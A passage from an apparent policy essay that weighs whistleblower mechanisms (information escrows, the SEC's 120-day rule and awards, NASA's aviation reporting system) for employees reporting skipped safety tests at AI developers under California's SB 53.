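In 2012 Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed information escrows, which keep a report sealed until a matching one arrives, so that people afraid to accuse someone alone could do it together. Callisto, an American nonprofit, runs one for survivors of sexual assault at universities. A survivor records details that identify the offender, and if another survivor names the same person, a lawyer contacts each survivor to explain their options.

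Escrows work only if a second person reports. In the Bangladeshi survey, Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment. Only 8% of those teams had a second worker who reported it. The equivalent figures were 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. An escrow that waited for a match would have left most of these cases sealed. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers interviewed only some members of each team and some victims may have stayed silent even with garbling.

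A theoretical objection comes from *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), which considers an offender whom a heavy penalty gives good reason not to create several accusers. A victim can then expect that the next person has nothing to report and will not support her. Reports become less informative, and offences become more common. A later version, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020), adds that publishing accusations only when two people make them cannot solve this problem.

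The objection is weaker for a skipped test, because four engineers who open the same folder see the same gap, whereas two victims of harassment usually suffer separate acts. If one engineer has something to report, the others probably do too. In Pei and Strulovici's model, fear of retaliation can then make reports more informative, because people are less willing to speak without good grounds. A company could bring the problem back by dividing its safety work so finely that only one person sees each result.

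Even when several people know, they may not all deposit a report. If each of the engineer's three colleagues has an independent 20% chance of depositing one, the chance of a match is about 49%. While the engineer's report waited for a match, the public would keep using an untested model. An escrow for AI should match reports about the same company, not just the same test, and should offer to release a single report after perhaps 30 days if its author agrees. A private body would be a better holder than the Attorney General, because a court might decide that the state had already received a report if it was sealed in a state office.

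### The SEC's 120-day rule

An employee who tells her company about a violation before telling the SEC risks losing a whistleblower award, because someone else might reach the agency while the company investigates. The SEC's rules remove most of this risk. If she reports to the agency within 120 days of telling her company, it treats her information as having arrived on the day she told the company. If the company investigates and reports itself to the SEC in the meantime, she can get credit for what it discloses.

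The engineer reported internally on 24 March, so under a rule like this she would have until 22 July to contact the Attorney General and still count as the first to report, even if a colleague called the hotline on 10 April. She could therefore give the company a fair chance to run the test before contacting the Attorney General.

Preserving the date when a whistleblower first raised a problem would have little value under AI law at present, because no award depends on it. The record might still help her prove when she spoke up if the company later dismissed her. The state would need to keep that date separate from its own deadline, which would otherwise start running before the state had heard from her.

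The rule also requires a record of the internal report. At a company where people usually talk rather than email, the engineer could lose her place because nobody wrote down what she said in March.

### Financial awards

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. The difference between health care and other industries in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of corporate fraud suggests that rewards bring insiders forward. Rewards also attract unhelpful tips. Tips to the SEC have risen sharply, and in one recent year two people submitted more than half of them (Beri and Baker, 2026, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*).

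California could not simply copy the SEC's formula, which pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, because the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is exactly $1 million. Without that threshold, the engineer could receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, or $100,000 to $300,000. That is much less than the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo reportedly expected to lose when he left OpenAI. In Europe, the same percentages of a €300 million fine would give her €30 million to €90 million, but the AI Office pays no awards.

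Awarding whistleblowers a percentage of the fine can also reward delay. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a 10% share of the fine could grow by $100,000 for every day the engineer waited to report. A legislature could deter this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, as the SEC does, or by paying a fixed sum. A fixed sum based on her lost salary and equity would suit AI better, because the danger of a skipped test has little to do with the size of the fine.

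If the state announced awards, it could also expose whistleblowers on small teams. After an award for information about a company's missing biological test, the manager would again have only four suspects. The SEC publishes awards without naming the company or the whistleblower, but with five large developers and few enforcement cases, omitting the names might not hide much. The state could instead publish only a yearly total, and wait to do so until several people had been paid.

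### Aviation's reports to NASA

American pilots who make a mistake can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA removes details that identify the pilot before it shares the report. If the FAA later learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they reported within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

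This arrangement gives the person who knows most about an error a reason to report it quickly. It also separates learning from punishment, because pilots send their reports to an agency that cannot penalise them.

Removing names from reports would protect AI workers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots land at large airports every week, but a report that "a developer released its new flagship model without the promised biological test" identifies the company at once and the team soon after. NASA's role would be easier to copy. A technical body without enforcement powers could collect reports of errors and near misses, combine those from several developers, and publish the lessons after a delay.

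SB 53 also has no direct equivalent to the pilot's protection. It penalises the company rather than the manager who reused the scores, so he fears his employer more than the state. A law could protect him from dismissal if he promptly admitted an honest mistake, such as loading the wrong results file. It should not protect him if he skipped the test to save time, since aviation's waiver also excludes deliberate violations.

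The FAA has a separate programme for companies. An airline can avoid a fine if it promptly discloses its own violation, before the agency learns of it, and then fixes the cause. California could likewise reduce the penalty for a developer that reports a skipped test within ten days of discovering it and runs the test immediately. The manager's superiors would then have a reason to act on the engineer's internal report before she called the Attorney General, and perhaps to search for other missing tests.

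The company might use those ten days to describe the violation as mildly as possible, so it should lose the reduction if its account was materially incomplete. The engineer should also be able to send her own account afterwards without losing her protection or any award. There are so few developers that officials could compare the two accounts every time.
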